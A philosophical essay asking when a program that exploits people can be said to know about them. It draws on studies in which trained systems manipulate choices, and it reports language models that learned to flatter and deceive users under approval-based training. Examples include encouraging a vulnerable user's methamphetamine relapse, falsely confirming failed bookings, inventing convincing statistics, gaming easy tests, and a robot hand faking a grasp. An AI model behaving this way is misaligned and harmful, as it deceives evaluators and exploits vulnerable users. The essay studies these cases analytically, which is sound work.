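Stich finds two possible replies in Dennett's writings. On the hard line, we switch from the intentional stance to the design stance when people fall short of rationality. Dennett wrote that intentional explanation cannot, in principle, predict lapses. A spectator may say that a player will forget about a knight once the queen moves, but this prediction rests on loose experience, and with rigorous support it would become a prediction from the design or physical stance. The odds engine's developers have supplied something like that support with several hundred thousand games. On the hard line, then,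 the engine's predictions of blunders don't involve treating people as believers at all. They would still count as a human model, since they carry usable information about how people choose.

The soft line starts from an ideal agent and weakens it, for instance by limiting its memory or reasoning. A search that stops after 40 tries fits this description closely. Dennett worried that any permitted amount of error would be arbitrary, like a rule that a chess game is legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. But the amount need not be arbitrary for the engine, because the developers can test different limits and keep the one with which it wins most often.

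That answer raises another of Stich's objections, that we often have no idea what a system ought to believe. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food. Similarly, if beliefs ought to be true, the odds engine should not believe that Xiong will reply like a search cut off after 40 tries, but perhaps it should if beliefs ought to help it win most of its games. Stich also argues that evolution favours useful beliefs over true ones. Kaufman tunes the engine's settings for each network and each handicap. If they stay the same from one opponent to the next, the engine's forecast for a given position will be the same after 20 losses to Xiong as before the first, whereas Shannon's penny-matching machine would have changed its records by then.

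Stich proposes similarity to ourselves in place of rationality. To say that someone believes something is to say that they are in a state like the one that would lead us to assert it, and the likeness depends partly on what else they would infer from it. This explains why the boy's bad arithmetic doesn't trouble us, since we make such mistakes too. It also gives us reason to hesitate before saying that the engine "knows" that players dislike strange pawn structures in the way the Lichess post suggests. A person who knew this could warn a pupil about such structures or expect unfamiliar positions to cause trouble in other games, and the engine does neither.

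### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

Dennett's theory is a form of interpretationism, on which having beliefs is a matter of behaving in ways that an observer can interpret as rational given those beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take up a distinction William Child drew in 1994 between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and supplemented interpretationism, on which certain background conditions must also hold. Without such conditions, even a thermometer might count as having beliefs, since we could interpret it as believing that the room is warm and wanting to tell us.

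Pure interpretationism counts the odds engine as believing that people will fall for its traps. One possible condition, from Dennett, is that ascribing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as an artefact or a physical object. The engine seems to meet this condition, at least for observers like us. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict all human behaviour from physics without needing to mention our beliefs. He argues that they would miss a pattern that is objectively there, and he could say the same about an observer fast enough to calculate all of Leela's moves.

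Another condition concerns the source of the behaviour. Dennett concedes that discovering some "people" were puppets controlled remotely from Mars would upset our view of them as believers. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so if the discovery matters, predictability can't be sufficient for being a believer. The odds engine resembles these puppets to a small degree, because Kaufman writes its opening book, the list of moves it plays before the search takes over. If a strange pawn move on turn three unsettles the opponent, the judgement behind it may be his, while a trap on turn thirty comes from the network and the search. A spectator can't tell from the moves alone which come from the book and which from the engine's own calculation.

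## A learning program that steers choices by allotting rewards

Leela's odds engines combine forecasts of human moves with a search for good ones, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their success. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built the two parts as separate neural networks in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. One network predicts what a person will choose next. The other, which they call the adversary, controls what the person experiences, such as which choices are rewarded. They trained it to bring about whatever target behaviour they chose.

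The training had two stages. First, people played a simple game in which nobody tried to influence them. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next, received each person's last choice, its result and whatever was on the screen, and gave a probability for each possible next choice. The researchers adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the choices people had made. They call it the learner model because it models a person learning a game.

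The researchers then froze the learner model and trained the adversary against it, because training against real people would have taken far too long. The adversary learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model kept running during these tests. It processed the person's choices instead of making its own, and passed its internal state to the adversary, which used it to decide what to do next.

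### Two squares and fifty rewards

In the first task, a person clicked on a left or a right square 100 times. After each click, a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face appeared. Before each click, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its aim was to get as many clicks as possible on one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. If it used up a square's rewards early, that square paid nothing more, and if it fell behind, the task assigned the remaining rewards to the last trials.

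Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. The learner model chose it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was somewhat less effective on real people than on the model standing in for them.

In simulated games, the adversary began by rewarding the target square several times in a row, until the player settled on it. It then rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the preference. While the player kept clicking on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards, which the player never saw because the game didn't reveal what the other square would have given. If the player strayed, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. One simulated player tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back to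 the target. The adversary assigned a reward to the other square on the next trial, when the player had just left it.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard formula that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and favours the option with the higher estimate. A new adversary, trained for these players, got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. It used different tactics, giving the target only a few rewards in the first half and using up the other square's rewards towards the end. When the researchers swapped the two adversaries, most of the effect disappeared. The one trained for people reached only 55.2% against the Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners reached 58.1% against the human stand-in.

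### Mistakes and trust

The second task measured how well people hold back a response. Over 350 trials, they had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle, which appeared in one trial in ten. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about a particular person's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people make more mistakes on them, but still spread them out, probably because people would stay alert through a short cluster. The researchers tested the two groups at different times, so part of this small difference may come from differences in who signed up.

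The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the trustee could return some of it. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a learner model to 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid random proportions. They then used this model to train two adversaries to play the trustee. The MAX adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and the FAIR adversary was trained to finish with equal earnings for both sides.

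Both trustees achieved their goals. MAX, which played 209 people, earned significantly more than the random trustee or FAIR, and FAIR, which played 155, left the smallest gap in earnings. MAX repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. FAIR also had to win people's trust before it could equalise earnings, because someone who sends only 4 units keeps 16, while the trustee has 12 even if it returns nothing, so no repayment can close the gap.

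### The choice-engineering contest

The task with the two squares came from a contest announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). "Choice architecture" relies on qualitative principles, such as the strength of first impressions, while "choice engineering" uses quantitative models of how people choose. Contestants could submit either a fixed schedule, which lists in advance when each option will give a reward, or a program that responds to the player's choices.

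About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the limit of 25 rewards for each option. Dan and Loewenstein tested several schedules on a simulated Q-learning player. One that put the target's rewards first and the other option's last produced 55% target choices. A schedule optimised for Q-learning produced 64%, although it couldn't react to the player's choices. A schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, produced only 53%. A program that adapted to the Q-learner's choices reached 70%.

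More than 3,000 people then played against the entries. The organisers' report, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach, and Technion UK (2025) adds that the best schedule was based on CATIE. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that their own entry, which used no quantitative model, beat all the others. Both conclusions can be true if the organisers' conclusion applies only to fixed schedules, which seems likely because the winning program was adaptive.

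The program's designers wrote it by hand, on the hunch that people are attracted to regularity. At first every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth in turn. If the player tries the other option, the sequence stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. The 262 people who faced the program chose the target 69.8% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points more than with the best fixed schedule. Favouring the target cost them money, as they collected about 25 rewards each, no more than they could have expected from clicking at random, while the least biased of them collected 28.

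### Where the knowledge lies

A trained adversary and a hand-written program achieved almost the same result, 70% and 69.8%, although with different groups of people. If success were all that mattered, we would have to credit both with the same knowledge of people, even though their advantages came from very different sources.

The learner model is the part of the trained system most reasonably called a human model, since it predicts what the person will do next. It is small, with ten memory cells for the two-squares task, eight for the response task and three for the trust game (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*). In the two-squares task, the adversary receives the learner model's state and predictions at every step, so removing that model would leave the adversary with little information about the player.

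Flint's test, which moves a system to a new environment, can also show whether the adversary accumulated any knowledge. Switching between human opponents could not reveal whether it had learned tendencies that nearly everyone shares, but switching between humans and Q-learners can. On the learner model fitted to Q-learners, the adversary trained for people scored 55.2%, which was 18.6 points below the 73.8% scored by the adversary trained for Q-learners. In the opposite direction, the loss was 18.3 points.

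This shows that training picked up something specific to how people learn, but not which network holds it. The human learner model has ten memory cells and the Q-learning one has five, so an adversary built to take input from one could not have taken it from the other. Presumably each adversary kept its own learner model during the swap, in which case the loss measures what the two had learned together.

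In the response task, the adversary's only inputs were the trial number and how many shapes of each kind had already appeared. No learner model ran while people played, so whatever the adversary had gained from the model was in its own weights. A fixed schedule is even simpler and could be printed on a sheet of paper. Choosing one schedule out of 6 × 10⁴⁶ takes about 155 bits, so the sheet can hold at most that much information about people or anything else. A reader who didn't know what the schedule was for would probably learn nothing about people from it.

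It is natural to attribute the knowledge behind the hand-written program to its designers, who started from psychological premises, including the idea that people test a guess by looking for evidence that confirms it. Dezfouli and colleagues gave their adversary a game, a budget and a goal, but they had to study simulated games to find out what tactics it was using. They built it partly to discover people's weaknesses, so they can't have programmed in knowledge of all of them.

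### Looking for the influence in people's behaviour

An inspector who can't open the program could examine its users instead. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues reanalysed the two-squares task and the response task using recurrent networks with only four memory cells, small enough to study geometrically. They looked for fixed points, states where a network settles if it keeps receiving the same input.

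In the choice task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary. If these figures are log-odds, as the units elsewhere in the abstract suggest, the choice probability rose from 44% to 75%. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the whole landscape of a person's decisions instead of influencing one trial at a time. That may go too far, because a network fitted to people under an unusual reward schedule could have different fixed points even if the people learned as before.

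They also found that a person's fixed point before the manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it (correlation −0.60), and that the 36% who resisted had been nearly indifferent at the start. They propose fitting such a network to each user's behaviour and flagging any drift outside the normal range. This audit could detect exploitation without determining whether the program has a model of humans. But the auditor would need to build such a model, which would also help a manipulator by identifying the people who are easiest to influence.

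### Whether a human model must be reusable

In the trust game, one learner model served two opposite purposes, taking people's money (MAX) and sharing it with them (FAIR). Neither adversary could do the other's job, so to switch from MAX to FAIR, the researchers had to change the score and train a new adversary. They did not need to collect more data or change the learner model.

This suggests a stricter definition, under which information about people counts as a human model only if it can serve goals other than the one it was acquired for. It would exclude the adversaries, the fixed schedules and the hand-written program. It would fit Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation, but not their argument about audits, which doesn't depend on reuse.

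But the learner model meets this condition only with help, because it took at least 200,000 training steps to turn its forecasts into a strategy for either exploiting people or treating them fairly. Whether information is reusable therefore depends on what is available to use it, which might include someone who can read predictions off the adversary's policy. The requirement also needs a limit. If a human model had to work across tasks, nothing in this experiment would qualify, since the model from the trust game is useless for predicting who will press a space bar by mistake.

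People's knowledge is often narrow too. A salesman may know how to sell to one kind of customer but not how to talk them out of a purchase. We would probably say that he knows something about these customers, though less than a colleague who can do both. Reusability seems better suited to measuring how much a system could do with its information than to deciding whether it has any.

### Dennett's dots

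All this relies on knowing how the programs were built. Someone who sees only their behaviour needs another way to decide when to credit them with knowledge of people, and Dennett's theory of real patterns offers one.

Dennett begins with six pictures, which he calls frames. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all of them by printing each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. It also added random errors, very few in one frame and so many in another that the bars are invisible.

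Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be sent in a shorter message that gives the rule (ten black, ten white and so on) and lists the few dots that break it. The list grows with the number of errors, and for the noisiest frame the message is no shorter than 900 bits. Dennett uses this comparison to define a real pattern, and his definition applies whether or not anyone has thought of the shorter description.

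He also rules out naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because the receiver would need a system that could name every possible frame. With 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, some names would have to be 900 bits long.

In a second set of frames, Dennett starts with blurred bars, then repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots in a column and gives all three the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appear, although nothing in the procedure specifies an edge. An observer can reasonably describe these frames, too, as bars with exceptions. A pattern can therefore be real even if the process that produced it contains no copy of it.

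Dennett argues that beliefs are patterns of this kind. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at them if we consider what they see and want, but tracing every photon and nerve signal would be hopeless. Describing people by their beliefs and desires compresses an enormous amount of detail and still gives good predictions. Dennett calls his position "mild realism". Fodor's stronger realism requires structures in the brain that match the beliefs, while Richard Rorty held that the pattern is only in the eyes of its beholders. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody will find by cutting an object open but which are real enough to support successful predictions.

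He accepts that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. One observer may use a simple rule with many exceptions, while another uses a complicated rule with few. If they bet on the next dot and allow for their errors, both can make money.

### Counting the bits

To apply this to a program that allots rewards, we need to count how much length the exceptions add to the description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, writes the total length as L(M) + L(D|M), where L(M) is the length of the description and L(D|M) is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data exactly.

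Take an invented example, in which a program plays five sessions of the task with the two squares. It makes two yes-or-no decisions in each of 100 trials, so there are 1,000 decisions in total. The receiver already has a record of the players' clicks and wants to reconstruct the program's decisions. If a description gets a share p of them wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 1,000 × H(p) bits, where

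H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The rewards can be described without mentioning the players' habits, for example as coming early for the target and late for the other square. Another description is that the other square gives a reward when the player, given the usual habits, is about to choose the target.

| Description | Its own length | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision listed | none | none | 1,000 bits |
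| No mention of habits | 40 bits | 200 (about 722 bits) | 762 bits |
| Players' habits mentioned | 60 bits | 50 (about 286 bits) | 346 bits |

Both descriptions are shorter than the full list, so both patterns are real by Dennett's definition. That definition is easy to meet. The budget allows only 250 rewards in the five sessions, so the rule "never give a reward", with 250 exceptions, takes only about 811 bits and is also a real pattern. The important comparison is between the two descriptions, which take 762 and 346 bits. Mentioning habits adds 20 bits but removes 150 exceptions, for a net saving of 416 bits.

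A fixed schedule gives a different result because it repeats the same 200 decisions in all five sessions. Listing them once takes about 155 bits, and specifying the repetition takes a few more. A description in terms of habits is longer, at 346 bits. By this test, there is no reason to credit the schedule itself with knowledge, even if its designer optimised it against a model of people. This partly answers the triviality objection, since not everything that exploits people passes the test.

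### Objections to the argument

The bit counts are sensitive to the language used to write the descriptions. In Gładziejewski's own example, an 8-bit rule for a string of 16 digits gets two digits wrong, and he counts one bit for each error, which gives a total of 10 bits. But it takes 4 bits to specify which of 16 digits is wrong, so the total should be 16 bits, and the rule saves nothing.

In the invented example, the phrase "about to choose the target" is short for us because we already know how people behave. A receiver who had never met people would need human habits explained. The learner model for this task contains a few hundred adjustable numbers, so that explanation might take about 2,000 bits. The description that mentions habits would then be about 2,346 bits long, far longer than its rival and longer even than the full list.

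The best reply is that the receiver needs this explanation only once, while the exceptions keep accumulating. At the same error rates, the description with habits becomes the shorter one after about 4,600 decisions, even with the 2,000 bits included. Over 10,000 decisions it takes about 4,900 bits, compared with 7,300 for its rival. The choice of language can therefore decide the result for a short record, but it matters less as the record grows. Dennett can also say that observers notice different patterns without this affecting which patterns exist.

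Another objection is that the pattern may come from the players and have little to do with what the program knows. If a program allots rewards by tossing coins, its players will still drift towards whichever square recently gave a reward, and their habits will make a joint record of rewards and clicks compressible. The invented example avoids this objection because the receiver already has the clicks, so only the program's decisions count, and coin tosses would not compress however regular the players were.

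The objection is stronger for the hand-written program from the contest. Its rules refer only to clicks, such as rewarding every third click on the target, and they are enough to reconstruct its decisions without mentioning habits. Habits explain why Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote the rules and why the rules work, but mentioning habits adds nothing to a description of what the program does. The design stance gives the shorter description here, so a mild realist should credit the designers rather than the program with knowledge of psychology.

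The trained adversary is a better candidate. Its exact rule for the task with the two squares consists of about 19,000 adjustable numbers plus the learner model, which would take far more than 1,000 bits to write out. A much shorter description is that the adversary hides the other square's rewards while the player is busy with the target. Any description that leaves out what players are likely to do next may have to be longer, but nobody has measured this for the real adversary, and the savings calculated above are invented.

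Replacing the human players with Q-learners also helps show whether the pattern lies only in the players or also in the adversary. Against Q-learners, the adversary trained for people reached only 55.2%. If the pattern lay only in the players, it should have done about as well as an adversary trained for Q-learners, so the result suggests that it went on treating the Q-learners as if they were people. A record of its games with people, however long, could not have revealed this, because it would contain only one kind of player.

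## Language models trained on user approval

Unlike the adversary that allotted rewards, a chatbot can describe the people it influences. It can reasonably explain why gamblers keep playing after a loss, because the language model behind it, a neural network that predicts text, learned from a large amount of human writing. Developers often then adjust the model so that people rate its replies more highly. If the adjusted chatbot exploits its users, it may be drawing on what it can tell us about people, or it may have learned a separate behaviour that happens to earn good ratings.

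### Training on simulated approval

The main experiments date from 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training, to win users' approval in four kinds of conversation. In the first, users discuss a problem such as gambling or smoking as they would with a therapist. In the second, they ask the chatbot to book something, and the booking tool returns an error message that they can't see. In the third, they ask whether to try something risky for the first time, and in the fourth, they ask political questions that reveal their own opinions.

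All the users were simulated. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and in most conversations the original Llama model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. They collected new conversations with the adjusted model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

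Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged addictions, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the dangers of things they were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

These chatbots exploited a language model's imitation of people. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained their adversary on a stand-in, but they tested it on real people. Williams and colleagues did not, saying that such a test would have been very costly and ethically difficult. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward bad replies in these ways. That seems plausible, but it doesn't tell us how well the chatbots' tactics would work on those users.

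### Picking out two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. In later runs of the therapy conversations, only some did, and in one run only 2% did. The chatbot could read notes about each user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The notes on vulnerable users might mention a tendency to follow suggestions without question, while the notes on the others implied that they made their own decisions. After training, the chatbot encouraged the vulnerable users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

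In an example from a run with 10% vulnerable users, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. The chatbot tells him that a dose is exactly what he needs if the notes describe him as overly dependent on its guidance. If they describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it reminds him of the harm a relapse would do and offers to look for alternatives. His history and message are the same in both versions.

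The selection step may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. It keeps a sixteenth (6.25%) of the examples, so if the vulnerable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, they could supply up to about a third of those approved.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

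### What selective treatment shows

A chatbot that flatters everyone may have no more information about its users than a penny-matching machine that always opens with heads has about its opponent. But if it flatters only the people who will reward it, something inside it must vary with the person.

Williams and colleagues also ran a version without notes, in which both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn which kind of user it had only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. If the two groups are equally large, an observer who sees a harmful conversation can raise the probability that the user is vulnerable from 50% to 79%. If the chatbot flattered everyone, the probability would stay at 50%.

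So information about the user affects what the chatbot does, but it may do so through a simple cue. In another version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and only users who liked red rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to target these users faster than it had with notes about gullibility. The notes conveyed the preference through varied details, such as a lucky red armband or a red stethoscope cover, so the chatbot had to recognise red in different descriptions. This required understanding language but not psychology. The same skill would let it recognise descriptions of gullible people without connecting gullibility to being easy to persuade.

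Williams and colleagues suggest that the notes about gullibility slowed learning because a safety-trained model responds more cautiously to users described as gullible, and so rarely produces a harmful reply. If this is right, the model's understanding of gullibility at first protected these users, and the feedback had to overcome that caution.

In the version with identical openings, no single word marks the vulnerable users, so a simple cue explains less of the chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot may have learned a rule such as "if the user welcomes encouragement, encourage them more", which still links a cue to a response, though the cue is now a piece of human behaviour. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition would favour ascribing a belief if many different cues led to many different tactics, and only the thought that this person will approve connected them. One could test this by removing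 the notes from the chatbot trained on notes about gullibility and seeing whether it recognises vulnerable users from their reactions alone. A chatbot that had learned only to look for certain descriptions would fail, but one that passed might still know only how such people respond and nothing about what they think.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict how people will rate a reply, then adjust the language model until its replies score well. Wen and colleagues did this with a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes to judge each answer and paid them twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong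 one. A second model wrote programs, which ten students judged. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of evaluators on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
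| Questions | Predicted votes of users comparing chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The starting models and the general method were the same, so the imperfect reward seems to account for most of the change.

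The question-answering model had invented evidence even before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it invented convincing statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. These tactics work because people in a hurry trust figures and consistency. But the model had no information about who would judge its answers, so it could only use tactics that worked on evaluators in general. This experiment involved real people, which the work by Williams and colleagues did not, but it did not show a model treating some people differently from others.

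The case for ascribing knowledge of people to the programming model is weaker, because no human ratings went into its reward. The researchers had noticed in a pilot study that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first. Most of this behaviour can be described as writing programs that pass easy tests, without mentioning people. The researchers supplied the psychology when they chose the reward, as the designers of the hand-written program did in the choice-engineering contest. The reward models for the question task had learned from human judgements, which makes them more like Dezfouli and colleagues' learner model.

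### The GPT-4o update

A similar case affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In its later account, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

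OpenAI's checks on the update failed. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Those results came partly from the same kind of rating that training had rewarded, so they were poor evidence that the model was good for users. Kumar and Garrabrant had described this problem in their argument about audits. The decision to release is also an example of their outer loop, in which developers keep whichever version people approve of.

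OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the model flattered some users more than others. The company had seen cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The episode shows that training on real approval can contribute to exploitation on a large scale, but the simulated therapy conversations are stronger evidence that a model can identify which users to exploit.

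### What pretraining supplied and what feedback added

Pretraining, the initial training on text, gave these models their language and a good deal of common knowledge about addiction, flattery and persuasion. The feedback taught them which replies earn approval and, in the therapy conversations, from which users. At least some of their stated opinions stayed the same. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained therapy chatbot whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said it never was.

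The researchers also had the chatbot write out its reasoning privately before replying. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that it had to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back. There are reasons to doubt that psychological knowledge guided the reply, though the reasoning makes it look that way. The chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training. The instructions repeatedly told it to find its deepest motive, and earlier research had shown that such reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The reply also praised the restaurant owner as an amazing taxi driver, a mistake that suggests the chatbot was following a learned script more than attending to him.

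A better test would change what the chatbot says about people and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Suppose researchers take a chatbot that exploits users described as gullible in its notes, and train it further on articles that falsely describe stamp collectors as easy to persuade. The articles contain no ratings or conversations with chatbots. If the chatbot then begins to encourage stamp collectors' harmful plans, its exploitation probably draws on the knowledge it can state. If it describes stamp collectors as easy to persuade but still gives them good advice, its exploitation and the knowledge it can state are probably separate.

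The researchers would need two more copies for comparison. One would have the same feedback training but be given neutral articles about stamp collectors, and the other would be given the false articles without the feedback training. Neither should exploit stamp collectors. The researchers could test the chatbot trained on favourite colours in a similar way. If it learned from articles that people who like red are hard to persuade and still targeted them, it would be responding only to the colour.

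*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs, so that its stated beliefs help predict its actions. Early language models did poorly by this standard, while highly capable ones did well. A current model might therefore be more likely than the small models of 2024 to apply what it learned in training about stamp collectors. But even if a model's stated beliefs predicted its actions well, that wouldn't show that the actions depend on those beliefs, because both could come separately from the same training text.

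The same problem arises for anyone who looks inside the network. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that finding information in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it. They also cite an experiment that tested for use in a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal record of the board, and its moves changed when researchers altered this record. Researchers could run an equivalent experiment on the therapy chatbot by altering whatever it uses to answer questions about gullible people, then checking whether it still exploits them.

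### Quasi-beliefs

We can answer some of these questions without deciding whether a chatbot really believes anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system quasi-believes something if, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, some with further conditions. Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

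In these terms, the therapy chatbot quasi-believes that dependent users will approve of encouragement. A developer can use this description to predict how the chatbot will treat the next dependent user, and can decide not to release it, without first settling what belief is. The blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) supports using the vocabulary because it is convenient in this way.

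The term "quasi-belief" is less helpful in deciding what the chatbot knows about people. The chatbot trained on favourite colours quasi-believes that people who like red will approve of encouragement, which was true of all the users it interacted with. Like the first quasi-belief, this one concerns how people respond, but it has nothing to do with human psychology outside the experiment. Calling something a quasi-belief also leaves open whether a chatbot could use the information for another purpose, which is what matters for Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation.

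The definition is the one interpretationists use, so the triviality objection applies to it too. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs and desires on the viable versions of interpretationism, and that simpler systems that produce no language also have them on many versions. Chalmers can accept this more easily than most, since saying that a system has a quasi-belief claims little about it. But a ban on systems with quasi-beliefs about people might well cover Shannon's penny-matching machine.

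Chalmers expects critics to say that language models are too inconsistent to interpret. He replies that a consistent core is enough, and that a model may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where it is inconsistent. The therapy chatbot is a hard case for this reply, because it says that recommending drug use is never excusable and then recommends it to certain users. Perhaps it has no quasi-belief on the matter, or it quasi-believes what it says but has a stronger quasi-desire for approval.

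He also argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the computer it runs on. If so, the knowledge that a particular restaurant owner is easily led belongs to the conversation with that owner, while the habit of exploiting such people is in the network that every conversation shares. An inspector would need to examine both the network and the chatbot's notes on the owner to learn what it knows about him and how it uses that knowledge.

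*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's contrary view that the characters we seem to meet in chatbots are projections in the user's mind. One of his reasons is that several models may produce a single character's replies. On this view, there is no therapist to know anything about the clients. Whichever view is right, the system would still treat dependent users differently from others, and an inspector would need to know that.

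### Seeing minds too readily

People readily attribute minds to machines. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that the better these models imitate human language, the more easily we see them as more human than they are, and that describing them with words like "knows" and "believes" makes this worse. Freire and colleagues give older examples. People who watched an animation of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, fear and escape. Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding because of superficial cues in its language.

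This warning applies most to the chatbot's account of its own motives, since fluent first-person reasoning is what leads people to imagine a mind. It applies less to the comparison of 75% with 20%, which doesn't depend on whether the chatbot seems to understand anyone. Freire and colleagues would let us use the intentional stance to predict such behaviour, but only as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system really is. Dennett's mild realism is a stronger view, on which a belief is a real pattern if ascribing it predicts behaviour well enough.

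A chatbot can also exploit people's readiness to see minds. If people give higher ratings to replies that make them feel understood, training on those ratings will produce chatbots that seem to understand, whether or not they do. Feeling understood by a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence that it understands if it was trained on approval than if its training never rewarded giving that impression.

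## A robot hand, an orchid and a spider that deceive

Training on approval can produce deception even in a system that has no language. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. The researchers wanted one robot to grasp objects, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

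In this method, a robot begins by moving at random. From time to time, a human judge watches two clips and picks the one closer to the goal. These choices train a reward model, which guides the robot's training, as in RLHF for language models. The cycle repeats, with new comparisons where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Presumably the hand happened to move into a position that looked like a grasp on the screen, a judge preferred that clip, and training made such positions more common. The researchers corrected the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

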